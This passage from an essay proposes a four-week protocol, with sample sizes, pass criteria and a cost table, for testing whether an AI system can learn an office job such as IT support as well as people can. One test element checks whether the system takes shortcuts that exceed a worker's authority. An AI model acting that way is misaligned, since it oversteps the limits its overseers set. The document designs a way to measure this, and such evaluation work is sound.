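| 30 of 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 of 100 | 3% |
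| 300 of 300 | 1% |

The bet's 20 proofs would thus be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%. The calculation also assumes the tasks are independent. Results on thirty versions of the same task are little evidence of performance on other tasks.

A perfect record is often the wrong pass mark. A good employee who gets 95% of assignments right would get 30 in a row right only about 21% of the time. It's better to set more tasks and allow some failures. Passing 45 of 46, for example, also rules out a failure rate above 10%.

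### A protocol for learning a new job

A reader of the bet suggested replacing one of its tasks with a month of IT support, done without human help. This is a good basis for a milestone because support staff have to learn unfamiliar software, remember what they did and plan for updates that go wrong. The following protocol tests whether a system can learn a new office job in four weeks about as well as a person. The numbers are illustrative.

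1. The developer hands over one system, including its harness, and can't change it afterwards. Each run may spend up to $5,000 on computing.
2. An independent organisation draws a type of office job at random from a long list. Suppose it draws IT support. It then builds an invented company with its own software, customers and partly outdated manuals.
3. It recruits 20 people with office experience but no background in that job, and starts 20 separate runs of the system. Everyone gets the same instructions and tools, and a manager who answers questions but doesn't supply plans. Testers record every request for help.
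4. For three weeks, the people and the system handle ordinary requests and get feedback. During the second week, a software update makes some earlier solutions wrong.
5. In the fourth week, each person and each run gets 60 assignments without feedback. Thirty are new problems, and 15 are altered versions of earlier ones. Ten depend on a fact from the first three weeks that nobody mentions. The last five offer a tempting shortcut that would exceed the worker's authority.
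6. Ten further runs of the system do the same job but lose their notes, and any changes to their weights, every night.
7. Two experts grade each piece of work without knowing who or what produced it. People who quit and runs that break down stay in the results.

To pass, the system must average no more than ten percentage points below the people's average, at 95% confidence, both overall and on the 25 altered and memory assignments. If scores vary by about ten points from one person or run to another, the margin of error on the overall difference will be about six points, so 20 people and 20 runs are enough. The system must also do clearly better than the copies that lost their memories, and it must never take the forbidden shortcut in its 100 opportunities. If those opportunities were varied enough, a clean record would put the true rate below about 3%.

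A pass would be strong evidence that the system can learn an office job without its developer's help, but it wouldn't show that the system is an AGI. A failure would be strong evidence that it isn't one, because ordinary people can learn the job and the developer chose the harness. A low score only on the altered assignments would suggest that the system had memorised procedures. If the people averaged less than half marks, the job would have been too hard and the result wouldn't count either way.

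The cost would be roughly half a million dollars:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the company | 4 staff for 3 months at $12,000 a month | $144,000 |
| Human participants | 20 people for 160 hours at $30 an hour | $96,000 |
| Running the system | 30 runs at $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Managers | 20 hours for each person or run at $40 an hour | $40,000 |
| Grading | 1,000 hours at $50 an hour | $50,000 |
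| **Total** | | **$480,000** |

That is about 18 times what ARC Prize spent on Astra's 62.7% run, but less than half the computing budget that Marcus and Brundage allow for a single task.

The protocol covers only one job at a computer, so a claim of breadth would require the same system to pass in several unrelated jobs, at a similar cost each time. It doesn't test physical work, learning over years, or the ability to choose worthwhile goals. Testers couldn't safely reuse the invented company, because a commercial model's developer could keep a record of everything the model saw. Since testers can't start building the company until the developer has handed over the system, the results would arrive at least four months after the handover, when the developer might already be selling a newer system.
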